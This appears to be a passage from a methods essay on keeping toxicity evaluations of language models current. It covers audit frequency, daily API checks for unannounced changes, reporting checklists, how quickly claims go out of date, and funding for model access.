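Brundage and colleagues propose audits of AI companies in which the frequency of each check depends on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, because these change slowly. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on the parts that change fastest, such as a model's behaviour through its API.

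The same principle works for toxicity. The group runs the screen whenever a model is released, but needs to review its criteria for choosing models only twice a year. During those reviews, it can also have people label a new sample of answers to check whether the scoring tool still works on current models.

The daily check is meant to detect unannounced changes. It raises an alarm when three or more of a product's answers to the 50 prompts are toxic. If 1% of the answers are normally toxic, this would happen by chance on about five days a year. If the rate rose to 10%, it would happen on about 89% of days. At Opus 5.5's prices, the check costs about $58 a year per product with short answers and about $790 with reasoning.

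A daily check can still miss short incidents. The update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was active for 16 hours, so a daily check would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling within that period, and a weekly check about a one-in-ten chance. Even a well-timed check through the API might have found nothing, since the update concerned the bot's instructions on X, so the group would have had to test the bot itself.

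Published scores should also lapse when the conditions they depend on change. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and lose its status when one of them changes materially. They note that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count. A toxicity group could start by marking a score as out of date when the developer announces a new version or new filters, or when the daily check raises an alarm on two consecutive days. It can remove the mark after a new screen.

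### What to report when the newest model is out of reach

Some published studies will still cover old models, because human ratings take time and a developer may restrict access to its latest release. Such a study can be sound if the researchers state exactly what they tested and limit their conclusions accordingly.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. It asks for:

- the exact model version, the provider and method of access, and the test dates
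- the model's place in its family, the reason for choosing it, the level of capability the paper claims to describe, and any comparison used
- the reasoning mode and effort, tools, supporting software and prompting method
- the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence

Gringras and Salahshoor would have journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact version, the claimed level of capability or, for models that have one, the reasoning mode. Most papers could supply these in about two sentences. The separate specification for the checklist has a different rule, requiring the version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

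A toxicity paper should always give the date. It should also describe the scoring tool and any filters, neither of which appears in the 13 item titles. Among the full texts in the audit, the share that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3% in 2026.

A checklist doesn't show how quickly a conclusion will go out of date. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from claim currency, which is how far a conclusion still holds after models and products have changed. A single paper can contain claims that age at different rates. The examples in this table apply his four categories to toxicity:

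| Kind of claim | Example | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Model A is the least toxic of its size | After a major new release |
| Behaviour of a product | This chatbot refuses requests for hate speech | After a change to the model, filters or instructions |
| Pattern of errors | Racist prompts draw out more abuse than general insults | It varies, since the pattern may outlast the scores |
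| Effect on people | Users stop using a chatbot that insults them | Often later, though the model still matters |

When a claim matters and is likely to change, Iacono recommends rerunning a small set of cases on the successor model, including borderline answers and important failures. He recommends publishing the results as a dated addition and leaving the original analysis intact. He also suggests adding a note when a journal accepts the paper, listing newer models and the conclusions they might affect. The framework is one researcher's proposal, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

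Authors should also explain which models they left out. A model-selection statement for an invented study might read:

> We chose models in January 2026 by number of users, then added one open-weight model from each family not yet covered. We tested Cedar 8B because we could run it without filters. We did not test Cedar 2 because it was released in June, after our raters had finished. We also did not test Rowan Pro because its developer had not admitted university groups. Our results do not show how toxic Cedar 2 or Rowan Pro is.

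Suppose the same study had ended with this conclusion:

> Large language models still answer abuse with abuse and are unsafe for classrooms.

A version that the evidence could support would be:

> Between 2 and 6 March 2026, we sent 300 hostile English prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Cedar 8B, with no filter, system prompt or reasoning. Detoxify gave 36 of the 300 answers (12%, 95% interval 9% to 16%) a score of at least 0.5. We did not test Cedar 2 or any classroom product.

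The revised version is less striking, but it will still be true when Cedar 3 comes out. It also gives other researchers most of what they need to repeat the test. It leaves out the claim about classrooms because supporting it would require a study of the products schools use, their filters and the messages pupils send.

### What funders can provide

Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that funders pay for access to models and make grants conditional on proper reporting. They warn that without money for API use, independent academics may be limited to older models on free services, while a few wealthy laboratories with close ties to industry test the newest ones. They have not estimated how much either measure would help.

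API fees are probably the smaller part of the cost of keeping toxicity tests current. A year of 40 screens, daily checks on five products and ten searches of 5,000 prompts each would cost about $7,800 at Opus 5.5's prices, assuming 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. That excludes scoring, human ratings and the researchers' time, and salaries alone would cost far more.

When and how funders provide money may matter as much as how much they give. If a grant covers three named models, those models will be old by its second year. Funders could instead set aside money for whichever models meet the group's criteria at the time, and pay a permanent staff member to maintain the prompts and publish the results. One shared screening service would also cost less than 20 groups each building their own.

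A larger budget doesn't help researchers if a developer refuses to sell the access they need, such as access to a version without filters. A large public funder would have more influence than a single university group and could negotiate this access for all its researchers, along with higher rate limits and protection from account suspension. It should also secure the right to publish unfavourable results.
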